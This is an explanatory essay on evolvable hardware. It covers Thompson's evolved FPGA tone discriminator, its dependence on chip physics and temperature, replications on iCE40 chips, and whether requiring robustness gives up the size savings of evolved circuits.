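# Does making evolved hardware robust give up what it gains from exploiting physics?

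## What it means for a circuit to exploit physics or to be robust

Evolvable hardware is the design of electronic circuits by an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate circuits, scores each one on a task, and keeps the better ones for further change. The field developed in the 1990s around chips that software could rewire almost instantly. Some of the resulting circuits were very small for what they did, partly because they relied on electrical effects that human designers try to suppress. Such circuits often performed worse, or stopped working, on another chip of the same model or at a different temperature. An engineer therefore has to choose between a circuit that works only in the conditions where it evolved and one that works across chips and temperatures but may lose advantages such as small size.

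### Evolving a circuit on a real chip

Much of the early work relied on commercial field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), as Layzell noted in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998). An FPGA is a grid of small cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in an on-chip memory, so software can change the circuit by writing new bits.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used the Xilinx XC6216 chip, which has 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell takes signals from its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. A function unit at its centre can compute any logical function of two inputs (AND, OR and so on) or act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one signal determines which of two others passes through. On each side, the cell sends out either the function unit's result or a signal arriving from another side, so it can pass a signal through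 while computing something else.

The configuration bits make a convenient genotype, the string that the algorithm alters. The circuit they create is the phenotype, which is scored. Thompson used the configuration bits of a 10-by-10 corner of cells directly as the genotype, which gave a string of 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell. No setting of the bits can damage this chip, because two outputs can never be connected to the same wire, so the algorithm can try any string, including many that no engineer would write.

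A run starts with random strings, fifty in Thompson's case. The computer loads each string into the chip and measures its fitness, a number for how well the resulting circuit does the task. To build the next generation, the algorithm copies the best string unchanged and picks parents for the other 49, favouring higher-ranked strings. It often splices two parents together, and it flips an average of 2.7 random bits per string.

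Fitness is the only information the search gets about the task, so the choice of score matters a great deal. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. His score was essentially the absolute difference between the circuit's average output voltages during the two tones. It had no term for the circuit's layout or timing, or for which tone should produce the high voltage. A circuit that responded even slightly to the difference in frequency scored slightly better than one that did not, so selection could favor it. In earlier experiments the score had depended only on whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and those experiments failed.

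This was intrinsic evolution, because every trial ran on a real chip. The alternative, extrinsic evolution, scores candidates in a computer simulation and builds only the winner in hardware. Simulation needs no special equipment, and an engineer can inspect the voltage at any point in the finished design. But Layzell pointed out that modelling even a small part of semiconductor physics takes enough computing to slow evolution badly, and that commercial simulators are built for designs that use transistors in the ordinary ways. Evolved circuits often use them differently. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, that John Koza's group evolved many analog circuits in a simulator called SPICE but could not build them, because the designs depended on conditions that are possible in the simulator but not in real components, such as extremely high currents.

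Evolution therefore fits a circuit to the software's simplifications when it is scored in a simulator, and to the device physics when it is scored on a real chip. The device physics here means the exact delays, stray capacitances and coupling between neighbouring cells of that particular chip, at the temperature of the room.

### Why a logic gate is an amplifier

A logic gate in an FPGA is a small group of transistors that amplifies, so device physics matters much more than it would if the FPGA's cells were ideal textbook gates. The gate's gain is the change in output voltage divided by the change in input voltage that caused it. Where the gain is high, a small change in the input drives the output all the way to one end of its range, and designers read the two ends as 0 and 1.

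A gate has to amplify because signals pick up noise on the way to the next gate. To leave room for that noise, each gate must produce a cleaner signal than the worst one it has to accept. In a worked problem from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, accepts anything up to 3.5 volts as a 0 and anything from 5 volts up as a 1, but it outputs at most 1 volt for a 0 and at least 6 volts for a 1. As the input rises from 3.5 to 5 volts, the output must fall by at least 5 volts, an average gain of more than 3. A device whose gain never exceeds 1 leaves no margin for noise, so it cannot serve as a gate.

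The gate is an analog component between its two extremes, with voltages that vary continuously over time. The digital abstraction is the set of rules that lets designers ignore this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) introduces the rules through a chain of analog blocks that copy or invert a picture. Each block adds a small error, so a voltage V comes out as V plus epsilon. Because V plus epsilon is also a valid voltage (for a slightly different picture), later blocks can't detect the error, and errors accumulate along the chain. Digital circuits prevent this by allowing only two values, separated by a forbidden zone of voltages for which no gate has to behave in any particular way. Each gate then restores a slightly corrupted 0 or 1 to its clean value.

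Digital design also needs rules for timing, because a gate's output has no digital meaning until the gate settles. Each gate has a specified propagation delay, an upper bound on the time from stable inputs to a stable output. For circuits without memory, the MIT course also bans loops, so that a designer can add up the delays along each path and know when the whole circuit will have settled. Circuits with memory need loops, but a clock usually lets signals pass around them only at fixed instants, after the gates have settled.

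What designers get in return is predictability. As Gordon and Bentley explain, the manufacturer can guarantee that a device will behave like its digital model over a stated range of conditions, and a design can then move from one chip to another unchanged. (Conventional designers also add guardbands, meaning spare time or voltage, and sometimes redundant copies of a circuit.)

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) argue in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that the drawback is that a circuit cannot use anything the designer's model leaves out. If the model treats transistors as switches, intermediate voltages and the brief transients during switching must not affect the circuit's final behaviour, or the model is wrong. But a physical circuit is a continuous-time dynamical system, and digital behaviour is only a subset of what it can do. Gordon and Bentley add that digital circuits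 tend to need more components than analog ones for the same computation.

Unconstrained evolution drops these rules. A circuit exploits physics when its correct behaviour depends on a property the rules would have suppressed. Such a circuit is not necessarily fragile. It may well work on every chip if it depends on how transistors of a given type generally amplify, but it probably won't if it depends on the exact delay of a single cell.

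### The price of robustness

Robustness can have an equally definite meaning. Let f(d, c) be the performance of design d in condition c, where higher is better. A condition is a complete setting: this chip, this temperature, this supply voltage. The operational envelope E is the set of all conditions in which the circuit has to work, and c₀ is the condition of the test. Two designs matter for the comparison:

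- T is the design with the highest f(d, c₀), the best score in the test condition.
- R is the design with the highest minimum of f(d, c) over all c in E, the best worst case.

The loss from requiring robustness is then f(T, c₀) − f(R, c₀). It cannot be negative, because no design outperforms T in the test condition. Operations researchers use the same approach in robust optimisation. The NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* explains that requiring a constraint to hold for every value in an uncertainty set is equivalent to requiring it to hold for the worst value in the set.

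Here is an invented example with only two designs and three conditions.

| | Test chip, 25 °C | Second chip, 25 °C | Second chip, 60 °C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Design B | 85 | 83 | 80 | 80 |

A is the best design in the test condition and B has the best worst case, so the price of robustness is 100 − 85 = 15. If the circuit will only ever run on the test chip at 25 °C, choosing B loses those 15 points with no benefit. If it ships to customers, B gains 23 points in the second condition and 80 in the third. The formula uses only the first column, and much of the disagreement over evolved circuits is about whether that is the right column to use.

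In engineering, though, "robust" usually means meeting a specification throughout the envelope, which is a weaker requirement than having the best possible worst case. Suppose the specification is a score of at least 70. B passes and A fails, but a third design scoring 92, 74 and 71 would also pass, while giving up only 8 points. The formula above gives the loss from choosing the design with the best worst case, and a designer with a modest specification may give up less. If the specification is fixed, widening the envelope can only disqualify designs, so the loss either stays the same or grows.

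### What a constraint does to a search

A requirement such as "at least 70 in every condition" rules out some designs. The best remaining design cannot be better than the best of all designs, so on a fixed measure of performance, adding a constraint cannot raise the true optimum. The optimum stays the same if the best design already meets the constraint.

But nobody finds the true optimum in a space this large. A genotype of 1,800 bits has 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible values, roughly 10⁵⁴², and Thompson's run of 5,000 generations with fifty circuits in each amounted to about 250,000 evaluations. Thompson and his co-authors had acknowledged that a genetic algorithm (the kind of evolutionary algorithm used here) cannot show conclusively that it has reached the global optimum. An experiment yields the best design found, and a constraint can improve that design. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the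 best possible circuit without any rules scores 100, but a search of fixed length usually stalls around 70. Under some rule, the best possible score is 90, and a search of the same length reaches 85. The rule then improves the result by 15 even though it lowers the optimum by 10.

Constraints can hurt the search too. Gordon and Bentley describe a disagreement about this. Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory gave their algorithm larger ready-made functions to combine, arguing that this made the search space smaller and the search faster. Thompson objected that each mutation makes a bigger change when the parts are coarser, so the small improvements that evolution builds on may disappear, and in the extreme case the search becomes no better than random guessing. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the task and the constraint. An experiment that compares one circuit evolved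 under a constraint with another evolved without it therefore measures the constraint's effect on the circuit together with its effect on the search.

### Constraints on behaviour and constraints on structure

A designer can ask for robustness by constraining either a circuit's behaviour or its structure. A constraint on behaviour states what the circuit must do and under which conditions, but leaves open how. For example, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding it for working on all of them. A constraint on structure restricts how the circuit may be built, for instance by imposing a clock or banning feedback loops. The Electrotechnical Laboratory group banned feedback when it evolved circuits in a logic simulator, so that no circuit could depend on the exact timing of the simulated gates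 and the result would work on any standard chip of the intended type.

Gordon and Bentley make a similar distinction between giving the algorithm knowledge about the nature of circuits that generalise and giving it knowledge about their behaviour. With a structural rule, we can deduce that a circuit will be robust, provided that the theory behind the rule is right and the chip stays within its rated conditions. A behavioural test gives weaker assurance. Thompson acknowledged that success was not certain, since no test could expose the evolving circuits to every combination of conditions.

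A structural rule also removes every design that breaks it, including robust ones. Suppose that design B in the table contains a feedback loop with no clock. A behavioural test keeps B, but a rule requiring a clock removes both A and B, and the best remaining design might score 75 in all three conditions. The loss would then be 25 points instead of 15, and the extra 10 would come from the rule, since B was already robust without it. A large loss under the conventional digital rules therefore doesn't show that robustness itself requires a large loss.

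The argument against requiring robustness is that an evolved circuit is small because it uses physical effects that vary with the chip and the temperature, so a circuit that has to work across chips and temperatures must give up that gain. The opposing argument is that engineers could never have used a gain that disappears on another chip or a warmer day, so they lose nothing by requiring robustness.

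## The case for unconstrained evolution and the size of the saving

Thompson's case for giving up the digital rules starts with why engineers adopted them. To design a circuit without simplifications, Thompson points out, an engineer would need the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it, and would have to consider all of them at every stage, which isn't practical. So engineers divide the system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts can affect each other, and use each finished part as a building block for something larger. On this view, the rules about structure and timing exist to make design tractable and don't make circuits smaller or faster.

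An evolutionary algorithm that tests every candidate on a real chip measures what each circuit does instead of predicting it, so nobody has to suppress the effects that a model would leave out. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes a recent use of this advantage. Networks of unclocked gates on a current FPGA were evolved for reservoir computing, a technique in which a tangle of connected nodes transforms a signal before a simple trained layer reads it. The gates produce analog-like waveforms on a scale of nanoseconds, and these differ slightly each time the same digital input arrives. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, doesn't work on such a circuit, and a software simulation would be slow and probably inaccurate, but trial and error on the chip is still possible.

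The algorithm, though, selects circuits by whatever the test measures, which may not be what the experimenters want. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports FPGA circuits that seemed to have evolved to oscillate at a chosen frequency but actually ran at a multiple of it. They scored well because of aliasing, in which a fast signal looks slow when an instrument samples it too rarely.

Thompson next claims that the larger space of circuits may contain smaller circuits. In one sense this is trivially true, since dropping a constraint can't make the best possible circuit worse. How much smaller it might be is an empirical question, and Thompson cited precedents. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" of 1949 produced complicated behaviour from a few valves and relays, and Carver Mead built neural chips around what transistors naturally do, instead of picking mathematical functions and then implementing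 them. These precedents suggest that exploiting physics can save components. They also suggest that evolution isn't the only way to get the saving, since Walter and Mead were human designers.

Unconventional circuits might also be easier to evolve. Evolution needs a path of small changes, each of which improves the circuit slightly or at least makes it no worse, and a circuit that an engineer planned from the top down may not have such a path. In a binary counter, for example, most changes to a single wire stop it counting rather than making it count slightly worse. The biologist Günter Wagner had argued, however, that evolution needs a kind of modularity, so that a mutation that improves one trait doesn't upset all the others. Thompson and colleagues replied that a circuit's "traits" are components of its behaviour, which need not correspond to separate physical parts. They left open whether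 complex evolved circuits would be modular in some unfamiliar way.

A more basic worry was whether evolution could, without a clock, arrange gates that switch in nanoseconds to do the many useful tasks that take milliseconds. Thompson and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 gates, each with a fixed random delay between 1 and 5 nanoseconds, and a target frequency of 1 kHz. The best random circuit oscillated at about 18 MHz. After 40 generations the best circuit had slowed to about 4 kHz, using 68 connected gates, and was still improving when they stopped the run because the simulation took too much computer time. It worked by beating, in which two trains of pulses at slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step and coincide far less often than the pulses themselves occur. The simulation ignored every analog effect except time, but it did show that evolution could produce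 slow behaviour from fast gates.

### A robot controller with three flip-flops

The same 1995 paper describes a first trial on real hardware. A two-wheeled robot, 46 cm across, had to keep away from the walls of an empty 2.9 by 4.2 metre arena. Its only sensors were a left-pointing sonar and a right-pointing one. Each sonar's output went high when it fired and stayed high until the first echo came back, so the length of the pulse gave the distance to the nearest object.

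An engineer would normally use timers to convert these pulses into numbers and a clocked state machine (a circuit that steps between a fixed set of states) to work out a speed for each wheel. Two more circuits would then turn the speeds into motor pulses. Thompson and colleagues replaced all of this with a lookup table in a memory chip. The raw sonar pulses went into the table, and its outputs drove the motors directly. Evolution set the table's contents, the clock's frequency, and whether each signal waited for the clock or passed straight through.

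During evolution, the robot's wheels spun in the air while a computer simulated its movement and synthesised the echoes. After 35 generations, the robot avoided walls well in the simulated room and in the real one. The controller the researchers analysed needed only 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops (which store one bit each), not counting the circuit that generated the clock.

They also ran two sets of controls, with three runs in each. When every signal had to be clocked, all three runs failed. When no signal could be clocked, the runs produced recognisable but much inferior wall-avoiders. The best results came when evolution could determine which signals were clocked, so "unconstrained" shouldn't be read as "unclocked", since banning clocks also constrains the structure. Three runs of each kind is a small sample. The clocked controllers that failed also lacked the timers an engineer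 would have supplied, so the failures show only that a compulsory clock was a handicap in this tiny architecture, not that a conventional controller would have done badly.

This robot also may not have relied much on device physics. An echo from a wall two metres away takes about 12 milliseconds to return, far longer than any gate delay, and the analysed controller's clock ticked only nine times a second. Thompson and colleagues expected fine details of the hardware to play some part. But much of the gain may have come from letting signals arrive and combine at any moment, which doesn't obviously depend on which memory chip the robot uses.

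### The tone discriminator

The field became well known through an experiment in which Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a 100-cell corner of a chip. He allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. He noted that either would make the task trivially easy, because a clock or a resistor and capacitor would supply a known time to compare with the input. Without them, cells that respond in less than 5 nanoseconds had to tell apart periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 millisecond, which are at least 200,000 and 20,000 times longer than their response time. Thompson reports that many people thought it couldn't be done.

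Each evaluation took five seconds. A tone generator played ten half-second bursts, five at each frequency, in a newly shuffled order without gaps, while an analog integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The roughly 250,000 evaluations took about two weeks of continuous tones, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

When the score was simply the difference in average voltage, a circuit that only copied its input to its output scored slightly above zero, because the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two square waves. Evolution got stuck on these useless circuits, so Thompson added two calibration constants that reduced their score to zero.

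The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying its input, with a ripple on the high half of the wave that was too fast for the chip's ordinary logic transitions. At generation 650, the output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone but still followed the 10 kHz tone up and down. Many generations of strange waveforms followed, which Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer", and at some point the outputs reversed, so that 1 kHz now gave the low voltage, without lowering the circuit's score. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. On an oscilloscope, the final circuit appeared to switch cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as soon as the tone changed.

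Although the circuit was evolved on two frequencies, it also applied a fairly sensible threshold to others. At the temperature where it evolved, its output was steadily high for tones above 4.5 kHz, steadily low for tones below 1.6 kHz, and switched rapidly for tones in between.

To find out which cells in the circuit affected its behaviour, Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the circuit. A program then clamped the outputs of randomly chosen cells to a constant 0 or 1, leaving each clamp in place if the score didn't fall. Clamping any one of certain cells in one corner did too little harm to lower the score noticeably, but clamping several of them did visible damage, so Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He was left with 32 cells that mattered.

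A few of these cells had no connecting path to the output. When Thompson clamped the ones in the top-left corner, the circuit produced stray pulses or responded slightly late. Clamping another, at the bottom right, disrupted the circuit badly even though nothing used the result it computed. Two working signals did pass through that cell, however. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he had no way of telling at that stage.

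### How the circuit tells the tones apart

Thompson and Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit in 1999. They first treated it as if it were digital and drew it as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contains several loops with no clock, so nobody could expect it to capture all of the circuit's behaviour. But it contains many gates, such as AND and OR, in which one input can fix the output regardless of the other. Whenever the circuit's input is high, a cascade of these gates breaks every loop in parts A and B. All the gates there settle within 20 nanoseconds and hold their values until the input goes low again. Meanwhile, part C, a loop around a single multiplexer, holds the output steady.

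The output changes only right after the input falls. Within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output is correct. It is low if the input was high for 500 microseconds (half a cycle at 1 kHz) and high if the input was high for 50 microseconds. The circuit also responds correctly to single isolated pulses, which were never tested during evolution. So it measures how long the pulse lasted, although nothing in it appears to happen during the pulse.

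Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They routed signals from every loop to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. They suspected that very brief spikes might be circulating unseen, so they built a small detector from two spare cells, but it detected nothing. They then simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, and built it from separate small chips that imitated the way the FPGA makes its gates. Neither version could tell the tones apart.

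The population's history gave a better clue. The earliest ancestor that responded to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. Yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not affect the logic, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

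This revealed most of the mechanism. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the pulse's length. Parts B and C convert that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce that stage in simulation, and it depends heavily on the delays along the wires leading out of A. The unconnected cells all lie on or right beside those wires, and altering the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells on the chip. The cells therefore influenced the circuit by fine-tuning its timing.

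Thompson and Layzell couldn't explain how part A starts in a different state after a long pulse than after a short one. Something on the chip changes with the elapsed time even though none of the logic is switching. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, the chip warming itself, and metastability (the condition in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1). They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but couldn't confirm it.

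*Evolution in Materio* describes a discriminator for tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz evolved in a liquid crystal display. The experimenters similarly assumed that capacitance inside the material supplied the timing. The liquid-crystal discriminator was much less successful than Thompson's, because some attempts failed and the best output was unstable. This work makes the capacitance explanation more plausible but is not evidence about Thompson's chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a replication of Thompson's experiment on a chip from a different manufacturer, the Lattice iCE40, which also produced a working tone discriminator.

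The analysis supports Thompson's central claim that evolution had found something outside the designer's model, since a faithful copy of the logic didn't work. It also suggests that any saving would come from how the circuit measures time. A conventional circuit needs a clock, a counter or a capacitor for this, while the evolved one uses an accidental property of the chip instead.

### How much smaller was it?

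Popular accounts have made the saving sound enormous. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) compares the evolved circuit with a conventional sound processor that has "hundreds of thousands" of logic blocks. It also misstates the evolved circuit's size as 37 gates instead of 32. A sound processor can do much more than tell two tones apart, so the comparison shows very little about how much hardware this task requires.

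Thompson himself was more careful. He called it reasonable to say that the circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He didn't build a conventional circuit for comparison. For the robot experiment, Thompson and colleagues described the usual arrangement of timers and modulators but didn't build it either, and an engineer who only had to keep a robot off the walls might have managed with less than that.

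Designing a rival to Thompson's tone discriminator by hand may not take exceptional skill. The rough count that follows is an original estimate, not based on a published or tested design. It assumes Thompson's conditions, with no clock, no off-chip components, and only the cell functions that evolution could use.

The rival would keep time with a ring oscillator, a loop containing an odd number of inverting gates. A signal that travels round the loop comes back inverted, so the loop never settles. With five cells at 5 nanoseconds each, one trip takes 25 nanoseconds and a full cycle takes two trips, or 50 nanoseconds. Suppose the ring runs only while the input is high. Then it completes

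- 500 µs ÷ 50 ns = 10,000 cycles in each high half of the 1 kHz tone, and
- 50 µs ÷ 50 ns = 1,000 cycles in each high half of the 10 kHz tone.

The ring drives a ripple counter, a chain of one-bit stages that each flip half as often as the stage before. In a 12-bit counter, the last bit turns on at cycle 2,048, so it turns on during every slow pulse and never during a fast one. Once on, it stops the ring so that the counter can't wrap around to zero. When the input falls, a latch copies the last bit to the output, and a reset signal clears the counter for the next pulse.

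Each stage of the counter needs about two cells. A cell can act as a multiplexer, which can hold a bit when its output feeds back to one of its inputs. Two of these in a row make a stage that flips.

| Part of the rival circuit | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ring oscillator | 5 |
| 12-bit counter, two cells per bit | 24 |
| Output latch | 2 |
| Reset | 1 to 13 |
| Total | 32 to 44 |

The reset is the least certain item. A multiplexer that holds a bit already uses all three of its inputs, so clearing the counter could take one extra gate per bit, plus a cell to delay the reset signal until the latch has closed. The lower figure assumes that a designer can avoid this.

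The evolved circuit uses 32 cells, so by this estimate it saves between 0 and 12 cells, at most about a quarter of the larger design. The estimate could easily be too low or too high. Five nanoseconds is an upper limit on a cell's delay, and if the real delay is half that, the counter needs another bit. The counter design might also need a few extra cells to carry signals, because the wiring only links neighbouring cells. However, every cell of the XC6216 contains a flip-flop that Thompson's evolved circuits didn't use. If the chip's wiring allowed a designer to build the counter from those, each bit might need one cell instead of two or three, and the design's total would fall to around 20.

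The ban on a clock matters just as much. With a 1 MHz clock, the two pulses last 500 and 50 ticks, and a seven-bit counter can tell them apart. By the same count, the whole circuit would need roughly 20 to 25 cells, excluding the clock. Thompson had a good scientific reason to leave the clock out, since he wanted to see what the silicon could do on its own. But most products that contain an FPGA already have a clock on the board, and an engineer working on one would have little reason to do without it.

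A paper estimate like this can't settle whether the evolved circuit is smaller than the best human design, but it makes a saving of ten times or more very hard to believe, at least for this task. It also doesn't show how much evolution could save if small circuits were rewarded. Thompson's score had no term for size, so the 32 cells are what remained after 5,000 generations of selection for something else.

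Thompson's explanation for the small number of cells has little to do with physics. In algorithms like his, populations tend to drift towards circuits that most mutations don't harm, and a circuit can achieve this by having fewer cells that matter. If he is right, the search itself accounts for some of the compactness, and evolution under conventional digital rules might also favour compact circuits.

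The rival circuit would also depend on device physics, since the delays of its cells set the speed of its ring, and a strict ban on unclocked loops would rule out both it and Thompson's circuit. But its delays need only be roughly right. The last bit of the counter turns on after about 102 microseconds, so the circuit gives correct answers unless the ring runs more than twice as fast as planned or nearly five times slower. Chips of one model seem to vary much less than that. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-made ring oscillator onto four iCE40 chips at room temperature and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Four chips at one temperature do not cover the full range of operating conditions, but the rival would tolerate changes in speed many times larger than this spread, whereas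 Thompson's circuit began to make errors when he moved it to another part of the same chip, or warmed or cooled it by several degrees.

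## The objection that an unreliable saving is not a saving

Those errors are the basis of the main objection to unconstrained evolution. Customers don't run a circuit on the bench where it evolved. If it needs only 32 cells there but gives wrong answers elsewhere, then it hasn't really saved anyone any hardware. In steps, the objection is:

1. A circuit is worth what it does in use.
2. Conditions vary more in use than they do in the test.
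3. An unconstrained circuit owes its saving to physical effects that change with the conditions.
4. So nobody can use the saving.

If the objection is right, the formula for the price of robustness starts from the wrong number, because it uses design T's score in the test condition c₀, where no customer will run the design.

The first premise is hard to deny, although people can disagree about what the circuit has to do in use. The second and third are factual claims, and experiments on evolved circuits provide evidence about both.

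### Heating and cooling the tone discriminator

While Thompson's population was evolving, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. The finished circuit worked perfectly across that 10-degree range. To test the circuit outside that range, Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C by placing a 60-watt light bulb near it, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening.

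Heat moved the boundary between "slow" and "fast" tones to higher frequencies, and cold moved it to lower ones. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz test tone (actually 10.4 kHz) was no longer steadily high and dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. A rise of 12 degrees had more than doubled the upper boundary, above which the output is steadily high, from 4.5 kHz. At 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone (actually 1.04 kHz) was no longer steadily low. A drop of less than 8 degrees had lowered the lower boundary, below which the output is steadily low, by more than a third from 1.6 kHz.

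These shifts are too large to come from gate delays alone, which typically change by only a few per cent over such a range. A leakage current would fit better. By a common rule of thumb, leakage in silicon doubles with every 10 degrees of warming. At that rate, the upper boundary would be about 10.2 kHz in the hot test and the lower one about 0.94 kHz in the cold test, close to what Thompson saw. A leakage current would also fit the guess that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during each pulse. But two temperatures are weak evidence, and nobody has measured such a current directly.

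Thompson didn't find the result surprising. The circuit's only time reference is the natural behaviour of its components, which depends on temperature, and evolution had never exposed the population to anything outside the 10-degree range. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the second premise holds for most products, because commercial chips commonly have to work from 0 to 70 °C, a range seven times as wide.

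The evolved circuit at least degraded gradually. Conventional digital circuits usually behave the same at every temperature until they approach their limits, and then fail abruptly. Gradual failure gives some warning, which can be useful, but this circuit began to degrade at temperatures an ordinary room can reach.

### Moving a circuit to other silicon

Thompson also loaded all fifty circuits from the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the best in the old region lost about 7% of its fitness. Fitness is essentially the gap between the average outputs for the two tones, so the gap shrank from about 5 volts to roughly 4.65.

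Whether that ruins the circuit depends on its job. Thompson imagined a circuit like this decoding binary data that arrives over a telephone line as two tones. A receiver that reacted to every stray pulse would make mistakes, but one that first averaged the output over many cycles could still tell the tones apart easily, as Thompson's test equipment could. However, averaging takes a capacitor or a counter, and the evolved circuit was interesting because it did without such parts.

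Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution there restored perfect performance. Thompson then moved this population back to the original region. Its best circuit did worse there, but another member performed perfectly.

This result complicates the third premise. The fifty circuits were close relatives, because the population had converged genetically before its fitness began to rise. If a near relative of the best circuit works in the new region, the basic method probably survived the move and only its fine adjustment was lost. The premise that the effects "change with the conditions" could mean that an effect exists on one chip but not on the next, or that it exists on every chip but with a different strength. In the first case, the saving disappears when the circuit moves. In the second, a slightly different circuit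 of about the same size can have the same saving, but the engineer has to find it. Thompson's result suggests the second case, although he didn't report how many cells mattered in the circuits that worked in the new region.

Comparing two regions of one chip is a mild test, because they came from the same piece of silicon and shared a temperature and a power supply. The circuit also performed worse on an XC6216 chip that had not been used to evolve it, but the published account gives no figure.

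Whitley and colleagues ran a harsher test on the iCE40. They evolved an oscillator by rewarding circuits whose output rose past 2 volts close to a target number of times per second. They describe the result as a reproduction of Thompson's "millisecond oscillator", which suggests a target of about 1 kHz. The oscillator was not very good even on the chip where it evolved. Its output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and its measured frequency missed the target by as much as 100 Hz.

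They then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output. The third oscillated at 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, which was completely different from its frequency on the home chip.

The oscillator was just as sensitive to temperature. When Whitley and colleagues heated the home chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to 0 volts. The circuit recovered once the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7 °C, no output appeared for several minutes, until the chip approached its normal temperature.

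This result strongly supports the third premise, but it comes from one circuit, evolved in 100 generations. Whitley and colleagues suspect that a one-second count may be too short to enforce regular timing. If so, the circuit was unsteady partly because the test didn't require it to be steady. *BitstreamEvolution*, the open-source toolchain that the group maintains, can reward a circuit for its pulse count, for variation in its output voltage, or for a weighted mixture of the two. None of these scores rewards a circuit for working on a second chip or at a second temperature.

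Differences between chips also slow the research. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate, and they describe this delay as their biggest obstacle by far. They couldn't save time by splitting the candidates among several boards, presumably because a circuit's score would then depend partly on which board had tested it.

### How much of the fragility comes from having no clock

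Any circuit that keeps its own time will vary from chip to chip. The frequency of a simple hand-made ring oscillator varied by about 6% across the four chips on which Whitley and colleagues tried it, whereas a quartz clock typically stays within about 0.01% of its nominal frequency. Some of the fragility of evolved circuits therefore comes from the lack of a time reference, and a human-designed circuit without one would have the same problem.

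A 6% difference does not by itself explain two dead chips and a third at 30 kHz. The rest of the fragility must come from how the evolved circuit gets a slow output from fast gates. A circuit can do this by dividing a high frequency or by subtracting one high frequency from another, and small errors affect the two methods very differently.

A counter divides its input frequency by a fixed number. If it gives one output pulse for every 8,192 cycles of a 9.5 MHz ring, the output frequency is about 1.16 kHz, and if the ring runs 1% fast, so does the output. On the four chips that Whitley and colleagues tested, such a counter would have produced between 1.14 and 1.21 kHz.

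Beating subtracts. When two trains of pulses have frequencies f₁ and f₂, the slow pattern that they form together has the frequency

b = f₁ − f₂.

If f₁ is 9.501 MHz and f₂ is 9.500 MHz, b is 1 kHz. If both run 1% fast, b also rises by 1%. But if f₁ alone runs 0.1% fast, it becomes 9.5105 MHz, and b rises to 10.5 kHz. In general, a small percentage error in f₁ alone causes a percentage error in b that is f₁/b times larger, or about 9,500 times here.

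The oscillator that Thompson and colleagues evolved in simulation in 1995 worked by beating. Nobody has shown that the iCE40 oscillator works this way, but beating could account for both its 30 kHz output and its huge change in frequency under heat. On a single chip at a steady temperature, a divider and a pair of beating rings can score equally well, so selection doesn't favor the divider. Dividers might also be harder to evolve, since most small changes to a counter stop it working.

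The evolved oscillator's fragility is weak evidence that every clockless circuit is fragile. A ring with a counter also has no clock, and it would be accurate enough for many purposes.

### Uses that need only one device

The second premise fails when a circuit will only ever run on one chip in steady conditions. A laboratory instrument may be the only one of its kind, and an engineer can hold its chip at a constant temperature with a small heater. Thompson's circuit would only need the temperature to stay within 10 degrees. But a heater and a thermostat are expensive compared with a dozen FPGA cells, which is about the most that the tone discriminator seems to save. The approach makes more sense for larger savings, or for jobs that no conventional circuit can do.

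A few applications depend on the differences between chips. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* gives the example of physical unclonable functions, circuits that turn small manufacturing differences into an identifier for each chip. Such a circuit would be useless if it gave the same answer on every chip. But Elektor notes that evolvable hardware doesn't seem to have found a mainstream application.

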